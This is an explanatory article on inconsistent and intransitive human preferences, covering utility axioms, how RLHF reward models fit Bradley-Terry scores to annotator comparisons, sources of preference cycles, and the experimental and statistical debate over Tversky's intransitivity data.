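# Inconsistent, intransitive and context-dependent human preferences

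## What consistent preferences are and why preference learning assumes them

A preference is a comparative evaluation. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee, whatever she thinks of either drink on its own. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy, some moral philosophers think satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well, and AI developers collect preferences to train chatbots. All of them usually assume that one person's preferences form a ranking. Since the late 1960s, however, psychologists have recorded choices that contradict this assumption. Some people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and some reverse their preference when the experimenter rewords the question, adds another option or asks for a price instead of a choice. These contradictions might be errors in expressing a real ranking, or a sign that the person has no ranking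 at all. Anyone who designs a system to learn from human choices has to assume one or the other, and usually does so through the formula they choose to model those choices.

### From a ranking to a score

Consistent preferences are defined using a relation between pairs of options, "at least as good as". If a person considers A at least as good as B but not the reverse, she strictly prefers A; if she considers each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out two properties that most theories require of this relation. It is complete if, for any two options, she considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever she considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also considers A at least as good as C.

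Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but not to be unable to compare them. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather save the pyramids at Giza from destruction or the giant panda from extinction. If she were indifferent, saving one minor tomb along with the pyramids should make her choose the pyramids, but it probably wouldn't.

Transitivity can fail without the person making any obvious mistake. Someone who dislikes sweet coffee might be offered a thousand cups, the first unsweetened and each later one with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A stronger violation is the preference cycle, in which a person strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

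In *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes for doctoral students, Dean (2015) states the theorem that numerical scores can reproduce a person's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Scores reproduce her preferences if, for any two options A and B, A scores at least as high as B exactly when she considers A at least as good as B.

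Preferences that match a set of scores must be complete and transitive, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. To prove the other half of the theorem, we can score each option by counting the options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything counted for B, so A's score is at least as high. If she strictly prefers A, its score is higher by at least one, because A counts toward its own score but not toward B's. If A is not at least as good as B, then by completeness she strictly prefers B, so B scores higher. No scores can match a cycle, because they would have to satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), and no number is greater than itself.

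These scores carry an order and nothing else. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 300, 2 and 1.

The best-known argument that a reasonable person must have transitive preferences is the money pump, in which a trader charges someone with cyclic preferences a little for each swap around the cycle. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued from meaning instead. He thought that "prefers", like "longer than", would make no sense if it were not transitive. That is a reason to interpret people's preferences as transitive where possible, but it doesn't help with a person whose choices keep cycling.

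### Four further conditions

Completeness and transitivity concern one person facing one set of options. Carrying her answer over from one occasion to another takes four more conditions.

The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as the psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated it for choice probabilities, requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same whatever other options are available. If a shopper buys a cheap camera twice as often as a mid-priced one, she should still do so after the shop adds an expensive model, even if she now buys both less often. She violates IIA if adding the expensive model leads her to buy the mid-priced camera more often than the cheap one.

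The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the same name to a condition on voting, and the two are easy to mix up. Arrow's condition is that a group's ranking of A against B must depend only on how each member ranks A against B. It involves no probabilities, and it applies even when the menu stays fixed and only the voters' opinions of a third candidate change. A points system, in which each voter gives more points to higher places, violates it because moving C up or down on a few ballots can change whether A finishes ahead of B. A committee can violate Arrow's condition even if every member satisfies Luce's. In work on models of individual choice, IIA means Luce's condition.

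Two more conditions concern how people are asked for their preferences. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) calls them description invariance and procedure invariance. Description invariance requires people to give the same answer under equivalent wordings. A patient violates it if she accepts an operation described as having a 90 percent survival rate but refuses one described as having a 10 percent mortality rate. Procedure invariance requires equivalent methods of eliciting preferences to produce the same answer. A gambler violates it if he chooses the safer of two bets but asks a higher price to sell the riskier one. Slovic uses a borrowed comparison with weighing to show how modest this requirement looks. A pan balance and a sliding scale will agree on which of two stones is heavier, and if they did not, we would doubt the instruments or doubt that weight is a single quantity.

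The last condition is consistency over time, which means that a ranking made in advance should survive until the moment of acting, unless the person has learned something relevant in between. Someone violates it if she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day takes the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110. In *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie writes that a small reward close at hand can temporarily loom over a larger one further off, as a low building can hide a taller one behind it when you walk towards it.

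### How RLHF turns comparisons into a score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases where this went wrong, such as programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written rule with one learned from people's judgments. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says it is used where there is no correct answer to check against, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

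1. The model produces two outputs for the same prompt.
2. An annotator, a person paid to compare or rate such outputs, marks the better one.
3. Developers use many of these labels to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a single score.
4. They train the language model further, by reinforcement learning, towards outputs with high scores.

Developers can skip the third step and train on the comparisons directly. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that keeping this step lets developers train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own.

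To get from labels to scores, almost everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator picks A. If the scores are equal, this probability is one half. Suppose three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probability that an annotator picks A over B is 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73. It is the same for B over C, because only the difference in scores matters. For A over C, where the difference is 2, it is about 0.88. To fit a reward model, developers start from the labels and adjust the model until its scores make the whole collection of labels as probable as they can. For example, if annotators picked A over B 73 times in 100, a gap of about 1 between the two scores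 makes those labels most probable.

These scores show how much better one output is than another, as well as which is better, and the fourth step needs both. Reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, so scoring 10 half the time and 0 otherwise counts as much as always scoring 5. The size of the gap between two scores depends on how reliably annotators agree with each other and with their own repeated judgments. A trivial flaw that everyone spots will therefore push two scores far apart, even though people care little about it.

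This is called the Bradley-Terry model, and it has several of the consistency conditions built in. It assumes completeness because it gives every output a score, and therefore every pair a probability. That probability ends up near one half whether an annotator finds two answers incomparable or equally good. The model also assumes IIA, because the odds of A against B depend only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, regardless of any third option.

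The formula assumes that preferences don't depend on wording, method or time, because it has no term for how the instructions described the task, whether the annotator was choosing or rating, or the date. Lambert mentions a dataset, UltraFeedback, whose makers formed pairs by matching a highly rated output with a poorly rated one. This is harmless only if people would have chosen the outputs they rated higher. The formula assumes description invariance only in part, because two phrasings of the same advice are different outputs, and a reward model can score them differently.

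If annotators choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, then r(A) ≥ r(B) ≥ r(C), so they must also choose A over C at least half the time. Statisticians call this probabilistic form of transitivity "weak stochastic transitivity."

The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistent judgments even when the scores are perfectly ordered. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and an annotator judges each pair once, independently. The probability that she picks A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4 percent. Under this model the opposite cycle is always equally likely, whatever the scores, because the score differences around a cycle add up to zero. Roughly one set of three judgments in eight will therefore be cyclic.

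Scores cannot represent a stable cycle of preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 percent of the time, over thousands of judgments. Each preference requires a score gap of about 0.85 in favour of the winner, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. If each pair was judged equally often, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score. Developers who looked only at the fitted scores would conclude that people had no preference among the three, when people had a clear preference within every pair.

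Lambert concludes that essentially none of the axioms behind a utility score hold for RLHF data. He says that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be intransitive for complex material. This is a summary on a slide, and it doesn't give rates for how often each axiom fails. How much the failures matter depends on how large they are and whether they cancel out.

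### Whether there is a ranking to find

Fitting a score to noisy labels makes most sense if the annotator had a preference before anyone asked. Slovic doubts that people generally do. He reads the experiments as showing that people mostly construct their preferences when asked, and he compares them to the umpire in an old baseball joke who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. He draws on the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who published a book on the subject in 1993. In this account, people may start from a salient figure and adjust it, go with whichever attribute seems most important, or ignore whatever the options have in common. People don't need to construct a preference for something as familiar as tea, but Slovic applies his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and gambles.

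The economist Charles Plott took the opposing view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. He held that people have coherent preferences but must discover them through reflection and practice, and that the contradictions seen in experiments are beginners' mistakes. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) pointed out a difficulty in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*. If experiments reveal preferences only when subjects have had enough opportunity and incentive to discover them, a defender of the standard theory of choice under risk can dismiss almost any contrary result by saying that the subjects had too little of one or the other.

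The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when someone repeats a question. If people discover their preferences, their answers should become stable as they face real consequences and have a chance to learn from them. Their answers should also converge whatever the wording, so that rephrasing matters less and less. If people construct their preferences, repetition may still produce stable answers, because the same cues will tend to bring the same considerations to mind. But the answers should change again when the wording or the method changes, and the answers people eventually reach should depend on which cues they happened to encounter.

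In *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) tested discovery against an idea closely related to construction, that people with vague values rely on the market price to complete them. He randomly assigned 200 students to small markets and asked them, in each of six rounds, how much they would have to be paid to drink a mixture of vinegar and a soft drink. The middle figure became the price. If the students were discovering their true valuations, random assignment should have kept the average valuation the same across markets. Instead, the share of variation in valuations accounted for by a student's market rose from 17 percent in the first round to 57 percent in the sixth, as valuations converged within markets and moved apart between them.

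That is good evidence that repeated answers can become stable without reflecting a preference people already had, though an unfamiliar and nasty drink is about as favourable a case as one could devise for the view that preferences are constructed. Tufano also tried to influence the students' first valuations by showing them arbitrary prices beforehand, but this had no significant effect. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel (2024) call the evidence for discovery mixed and cite several experiments in which choices moved closer to the standard of rationality as people gained experience. An annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question, and never acts on either, gets little such experience.

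An annotator may also have no preference to discover and little from which to construct one. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because the task demands one. They propose looking for non-attitudes by repeating the same item in a later session, and for constructed preferences by rewording it. The effect on labels may be considerable, since the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts when they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators. They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. The Bradley-Terry model converts that 75 percent to a score gap of about 1.1. It would give the same gap if the annotator always picked A under three wordings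 of the instructions and B under a fourth.

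## Three sources of preference cycles: noise, comparison by attributes and pooled judges

Suppose a set of labels ranks answer A over B, B over C and C over A. One annotator with a clear ranking may have made a mistake. She may instead have compared the answers by their attributes, using a rule that can produce a cycle without any mistake. Or the labels may come from several annotators whose rankings are each consistent but differ from one another. The cause matters to a developer because asking again usually removes cycles that come from mistakes but not the other two kinds.

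### Slips around a real ranking

Suppose an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the wrong answer in any pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs. Her three choices can turn out in eight ways, of which six match some ranking and two are cycles. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A if she gets the first two pairs right and the third wrong, which has probability (1 − e)²e. The opposite cycle takes two errors and one right answer, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e).

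An error rate of 10 percent therefore produces a cycle 9 percent of the time. If she flips a coin for each pair, e is one half and she produces a cycle 25 percent of the time. The economists Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give 25 percent as the most that random errors around a transitive ranking can produce. That limit holds as long as she doesn't get A against C wrong more often than the other pairs. Usually she won't, since A and C are furthest apart in her ranking. But A against C might be the hardest comparison if neighbours differ in one obvious respect while A and C differ in several. If she were always right about the neighbours and wrong about A and C 40 percent of the time, she would produce a cycle 40 percent of the time.

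With a 10 percent error rate, one cycle is nine times as common as the other (8.1 percent against 0.9 percent), but under the Bradley-Terry model the two are equally common. Some experimenters have treated a surplus of cycles in one direction as evidence of intransitive preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) point out in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that transitive preferences with random errors can also produce such a surplus.

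They prefer to measure the error rate directly, by asking the same question twice. Someone whose answer changes was right once and wrong once, so if the error rate is e, the share of changed answers should be 2e(1 − e). If 32 percent of answers change, e is 0.2. The method doesn't assume that preferences are transitive. It allows each person to have her own true preferences, which may include cycles, and each pair of options to have its own error rate. If true preferences are transitive and all pairs share one error rate, the share of triples that are cyclic should be half the share of answers that change. If 32 percent of answers changed and 16 percent of triples were cyclic, there would be no reason to suspect any cause but slips.

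With a 10 percent error rate, taking the majority of three answers on each pair cuts the cycle rate from 9 percent to 2.7 percent, and taking the majority of five cuts it to 0.8 percent. The coin-flipper's cycle rate stays at 25 percent no matter how many answers are collected on each pair.

### Rules that run in a circle

Someone looking for a flat might care most about her commute but ignore differences of 10 minutes or less. When two flats' commutes are that close, she chooses by size.

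| Flat | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 minutes | 70 m² |
| B | 32 minutes | 60 m² |
| C | 24 minutes | 50 m² |

A and B are 8 minutes apart, so she takes A, the larger. B and C are also 8 minutes apart, so she takes B. But A and C are 16 minutes apart, so she takes C.

Her rule is a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because, as in a dictionary, the second attribute matters only when the first doesn't separate the options. It is a semiorder because small differences are ignored. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, say that one option is better than another if it is ahead by more than a fixed threshold on the first criterion that distinguishes them.

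In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Tversky (1969) gives a case where the threshold is sensible. An employer who values intelligence far above experience, but knows that IQ scores are imprecise, might ignore gaps of up to 3 points and hire the more experienced candidate. Each decision looks reasonable, but the choices can form a cycle because two gaps small enough to ignore can add up to one that is too large to ignore. Labelling guidelines that told annotators to put accuracy first and settle near-ties on clarity could produce cycles in the same way.

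A person's preferences can cycle even when she takes every attribute into account. Tversky studied these cycles within a broader additive difference model, in which a person takes the difference between two options on each attribute, converts it into points, and adds up the points for and against. Suppose the flat-hunter gives 10 points for each extra square metre and, for the commute, squares the number of minutes saved. Between A and B, A gets 100 points for size and B gets 64 for its commute, so she takes A. The points are the same between B and C, so she takes B. Between A and C, A gets 200 points for size but C gets 256 for its commute, so she takes C.

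The cycle arises because she applies a nonlinear function to the differences between flats. If she instead squared each flat's own commute, to reflect finding long commutes disproportionately unpleasant, every flat would have a fixed score and no cycle could arise. A cycle would also be impossible if points grew in proportion to differences, because adding up the differences between two flats would then be the same as subtracting one total score from the other.

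In the extreme case, the better answer on each attribute gets one point, however large the difference. Suppose three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on brevity. An annotator who picks the answer with more points prefers A to B (accuracy and brevity), B to C (accuracy and clarity) and C to A (clarity and brevity).

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, applies similar arithmetic to gambles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez class it as an additive difference model, with the possible states of the world in the place of attributes. A person imagines, for each state, what she would have won by choosing otherwise, and large regrets weigh more than in proportion. Suppose a spinner is equally likely to stop on red, green or blue:

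- Gamble A pays £30 on red, £20 on green and £10 on blue.
- Gamble B pays £20, £10 and £30.
- Gamble C pays £10, £30 and £20.

All three gambles offer equal chances of £10, £20 and £30, so someone who looked only at her own winnings would be indifferent. Someone who squares the differences prefers B to A, because A is £10 better on two colours (100 points each) and B is £20 better on the third (400 points). The same calculation leads her to prefer C to B and A to C, which completes a cycle. Someone who chose the gamble that was better on more colours would have the reverse cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

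Those gambles all depend on one spin. In 1959 the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła showed that independent gambles can also form a cycle if one always picks whichever is more likely to pay more. Butler and Pogrebna illustrate the paradox with a fund manager who will reward a broker for choosing the portfolio that does best. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B yields $3 million for certain. C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. All three yield $3 million on average. A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. C beats A whenever C yields $5 million, and also when C yields $2 million and A yields $1 million, for a total probability of 1/3 + 2/9, or 5/9. The smallest of the three winning probabilities in such a cycle can never exceed 61.8 percent, but a cycle only requires all three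 to be above 50 percent.

Here the cycle serves the manager's purpose, because she would have a lower chance of winning if she assumed transitivity and chose A over C without checking.

Non-transitive dice work the same way. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) uses three sets of numbers, {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. A random draw from the first set beats one from the second with probability 5/9, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first with the same probability. If each set stands for a language model and each number for the quality of an output, all the outputs can be ranked on a single scale, but the models' win rates still form a cycle. A cycle in a table of head-to-head win rates therefore doesn't prove that the judges were inconsistent.

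### Several judges, or one who changes her criterion

Munos and colleagues reuse the nine numbers as scores that three people give to three answers. The first person gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 3 (ranking CAB), the second gives 4, 6 and 5 (BCA), and the third gives 9, 8 and 7 (ABC). Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. The group's choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though each person's ranking is consistent.

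One person can produce the same percentages. The rankings by accuracy, clarity and brevity above were ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose an annotator judges each pair by one of these criteria, picked at random with equal chances. She will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A model in which each choice comes from one of several transitive rankings, drawn at random, is called a mixture model. If she draws a new criterion for each pair, her three choices form that cycle with probability 8/27, or about 30 percent, and the opposite cycle with probability 1/27. If she draws one criterion per round and uses it for all three pairs, she never cycles within a round, but over many rounds she still chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

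The classical calculation of how often majorities cycle assumes that each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three options. Three voters can hold 216 combinations of rankings, of which 12 give a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18, or 5.6 percent. As the number of voters grows, it approaches 8.8 percent. The chance would be 25 percent, as for the coin-flipper, if the three majorities were independent. But a voter who prefers A to B and B to C can't also prefer C to A, so anyone who supports one side of a cycle is less likely to support each of the other two. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, derive the covariances, which amount to a correlation of −1/3 between any two sides and give the 8.8 percent. When they instead drew the population shares of the six rankings at random, about 6 percent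 of the draws gave a cycle.

Their main interest is in what happens with many options, since a language model can answer a prompt in endless ways and a single majority cycle is enough to defeat any set of scores. They prove that if at least three judges each rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof is short for three judges. Divide the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none does is 17/18 multiplied by itself once for each group. That is about 56 percent for 30 responses and 0.3 percent for 300.

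The theorem concerns whether there is at least one cycle, which is a weak requirement when there are millions of triples. With three judges, the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 1 in 18, however many responses they rank.

The assumption that all rankings are equally likely also matters a lot. It means that judges have no tendency to agree and are as likely to rank gibberish first as a good answer. Judges who share a ranking never produce a cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that an odd number of judges will also have transitive majority preferences if the options lie on a line, such as from short to long, and each judge prefers options closer to her own ideal.

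Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equal likelihood is often unrealistic, and they extend the theorem to a model named after Luce. In this model, each response has a positive weight, and a judge ranks the responses by repeatedly picking one from those that remain, with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, cycles still become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, but the theorem's constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of judges.

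Under this extension, a reward model could still fit the whole population's preferences perfectly. In the Luce model, the probability that a judge ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores. With unequal weights, cycles appear only because a small panel doesn't reproduce the population's preferences exactly. For three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, three judges produce a majority cycle 2.5 percent of the time, and 101 judges do so less than once in a thousand. Such cycles are closer to the slips of a single annotator than to a conflict of values. If the weights are equal, the population is evenly split on every pair, and cycles persist however large the panel is, though on very thin majorities. Liu and colleagues caution that in practice labellers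 typically rank only a few responses.

### Telling the sources apart

Repeating the comparisons helps distinguish cycles caused by random errors from those caused by a consistent rule. If someone with a 10 percent error rate judges the same three pairs in two sessions, she produces the same cycle both times in 0.7 percent of cases. The annotator who draws a new criterion for every pair does so in about 9 percent of cases, and the flat-hunter does so in all of them.

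A researcher needs to know who made each judgment to detect pooling. If the same people judged all three pairs, separating the judgments behind a Condorcet cycle by judge reveals a transitive ranking for each person. This can't be done if each annotator judged only one pair, even if the annotators' identities are known.

Even when the judges aren't identified, the percentages can rule out pooling as the only cause of a cycle. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three sides of a cycle, so in a mixture of rankings the percentages for the three sides can't add up to more than 200. This limit is called the triangle inequality. Three majorities of 70 percent add up to 210, so pooling transitive rankings can't produce them by itself. Birnbaum and Gutierrez warn, however, that a group can satisfy the inequality while many of its members are intransitive. If half the group cycled one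 way and half the other, every pair would split evenly and the total would be 150, although nobody had a transitive ranking.

Annotators can also record the reason for each choice. For the annotator who switches between accuracy, clarity and brevity, the choices made for any one reason will fit a ranking. The same is true of the flat-hunter, who chose A over B and B over C for size, and C over A for the commute. When a pair is repeated, the flat-hunter gives the same reason as before, because the gap in commuting time determines which attribute she uses, while the annotator may well give a different reason and make a different choice.

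## Whether individual people choose in cycles: experiments and statistical tests

Experimenters have recorded cyclic choices since the 1950s without much difficulty. Researchers disagree about whether these choices reflect cyclic preferences or whether slips and changes of mind can explain them.

### Experiments that produced cycles

The mathematician Kenneth May published one of the earliest experiments in 1954. He had 62 college students choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. In each pair, one partner was better on two of the three attributes, and 17 students always chose that partner, forming the cycle X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Nobody produced the opposite cycle.

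That looks systematic, but each student answered each question only once. Another 21 students gave the ranking X, Y, Z, which differs from the cycle only in the choice between X and Z. If all 38 had preferred X to Y and Y to Z, but guessed between X and Z because the choice was hard, about 19 of them would have produced the cycle.

Tversky put the same questions to the same people many times. His 1969 experiment used five gambles, each of which paid either the prize or nothing:

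| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. He first tested 18 students on the four neighbouring pairs and on A against E, three times each. He invited back only the eight who had mostly behaved as he expected. Those eight chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

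Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reprint some of the results. The first of the eight students chose the gamble on the left over the gamble at the top in these percentages of trials:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 70 | 45 | 15 |
| B | | 85 | 65 | 40 |
| C | | | 80 | 60 |
| D | | | | 85 |

This student usually chose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, but chose E over A 85 percent of the time.

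In 1991 the economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested for the cycle that regret theory predicts and found it significantly more often than the opposite cycle. As the previous section explained, people with transitive preferences who sometimes choose by mistake can produce the same imbalance. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and could explain the choices by transitive preferences and errors, but only with some error rates above 25 percent, which is high for choices between two simple gambles.

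### What each test rules out

Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. He then tested whether these preferences were transitive, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. The student in the table chose A over C 70 percent of the time and C over E 60 percent of the time. Under this condition, the student should have chosen A over E at least half the time, but did so only 15 percent of the time. Tversky reported statistically significant violations for five of the eight students.

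A real violation rules out a fixed ranking if the student slips less than half the time on each pair, because most answers on every pair would then follow the ranking. It doesn't rule out a ranking that changes. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a dissertation advisor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer of two meeting places. On any given day she has a ranking of the places A, B and C. Across the three days, like the annotator who switched between criteria, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

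Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

Here P(A,B) is the proportion of times a person chooses A over B. This is another form of the 200 percent limit from the previous section, since P(C,A) is 1 − P(A,C).

The advisor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly at the limit, and so allowed. Someone who followed the same cycle in 80 percent of their choices on each pair would get 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, which no mixture of transitive rankings can produce. For gambles A, C and E, Tversky's student gets 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15.

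Slips can break the triangle inequality, though. Regenwetter and colleagues describe another advisor, who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C only 70 percent. These rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but give a total of 1.1, and they say that only this advisor's rationality, of the two, could be questioned. But the psychologist Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows that a person with a single transitive ranking would produce the same rates by slipping 10 percent of the time on the neighbouring pairs and 30 percent of the time on A against C.

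Weak stochastic transitivity can fail because a person's ranking changes, and the triangle inequality can fail because of slips. If the same three options fail both tests, a changing ranking combined with slips can't explain it, as long as the slip rate for each pair is below one half and doesn't depend on the person's current ranking. Slips of this kind only pull a choice rate towards 50 percent, so if all three rates around the cycle are above 50 percent, they would have been at least as high without slips. If they also add up to more than 200 percent, no mixture of rankings could have produced them. Tversky's student fails both tests, choosing A over C, C over E and E over A at rates of 70, 60 and 85 percent, a total of 215. The remaining question is whether 20 answers per pair are enough to show that the extra 15 points are real.

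### The reanalysis of Tversky's data

They are not enough for that student. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that someone with a legitimate mixture of rankings would break the triangle inequality by at least this much about a third of the time. Six of Tversky's eight students broke it in the raw figures, but only one did so clearly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05).

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already weakened the evidence from tests of weak stochastic transitivity. They showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution, and when they corrected it, only one student's violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. Ranyard and colleagues have since applied a more accurate test and found significant violations for three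 of the eight students.

Two of those three students also violated the triangle inequality. One of them chose A over D 60 percent of the time, D over E every time, and E over A 75 percent of the time, and these percentages add up to 235. The two students' choices are good evidence of cyclic preferences. But they were among the eight students Tversky had picked from a group of 18 because they looked most likely to cycle.

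Regenwetter and colleagues then ran the experiment with 18 undergraduates, without preselecting participants. They updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 prices and added two sets of gambles, one with cash prizes, all worth the same on average, and one with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between to make it harder to remember earlier answers. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in both cash sets, and no student did so in the non-cash set. In 23 of the 54 sets of answers, the choice rates satisfied every inequality exactly.

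These results also show why counting cycles is a poor test. With five gambles and 20 rounds, each student had 200 opportunities to produce a cycle of three. The student with the significant violations produced 29 cycles in one set and 46 in the other, but another student produced 55 without any significant violation. Someone who flipped a coin on every question would produce about 50. Students couldn't say that they were indifferent, so those who were had to choose arbitrarily.

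Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose choice rates were drawn at random from outside the permitted region, and estimated that their test would detect a violation about 77 percent of the time. It would detect violations less often in people whose rates were only just outside the region.

They also applied the test to 107 sets of group data, including results from May and from Loomes and his colleagues. Only four sets significantly violated the inequality, and chance alone could produce about five. This is weaker evidence for transitivity than it looks, because people who cycle in opposite directions cancel each other out in group data.

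### Birnbaum's objections and the true-and-error model

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was "underwhelming" but rejected the test. His first objection was that choice rates for separate pairs don't show whether a person's choices within a round form a cycle. Suppose two people each judge the same three pairs in 100 rounds. The first person's choices follow the ranking ABC in 33 rounds, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34. The second chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds, and the exact opposite in 34. Their choice rates are almost identical, and both satisfy the triangle inequality, yet only the second person chooses in cycles, and does so in every round. Round-by-round answers would reveal the difference, but Tversky's no longer exist in that form.

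Birnbaum's second objection concerned the assumption that every answer is independent of the others, as if people drew a new ranking for each question. He thinks it more likely that people keep the same preferences through a short session and make slips. His true-and-error model separates slips from real changes by asking each question twice in a session. As before, the share of answers that change gives the error rate, e. The model also estimates p, the proportion of sessions in which a person truly prefers A to B, from how often she chooses A both times:

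P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

Suppose that over 100 sessions she chooses A both times in 57, B both times in 25, and changes her answer in 18. The 18 changes imply an error rate of 10 percent, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The 57 sessions then imply p = 0.7, so she truly prefers B in three sessions out of ten. She chooses A in 66 percent of all her answers, so if her answers were independent, she would change them in about 45 sessions instead of 18.

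To test transitivity, the experimenter asks about all three pairs twice per session, which allows 64 combinations of answers. A computer program uses the frequency of each combination to estimate the three error rates and the proportion of sessions in which the person truly had each of eight patterns (six rankings and two cycles). The program then fits the answers again without the cycles. If the fit is significantly worse, the person had a true cycle in at least some sessions.

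Repeating each question within a session can show whether slips around one ranking caused the second advisor's rates of 90, 90 and 70 percent. If they did, two answers to the same question within a session should differ 18 percent of the time for each neighbouring pair and 42 percent of the time for A against C. If the answers never differed, slips couldn't be the cause, and the advisor must have had a true cycle in at least one session in ten, because the rates exceed the triangle inequality's limit by 0.1.

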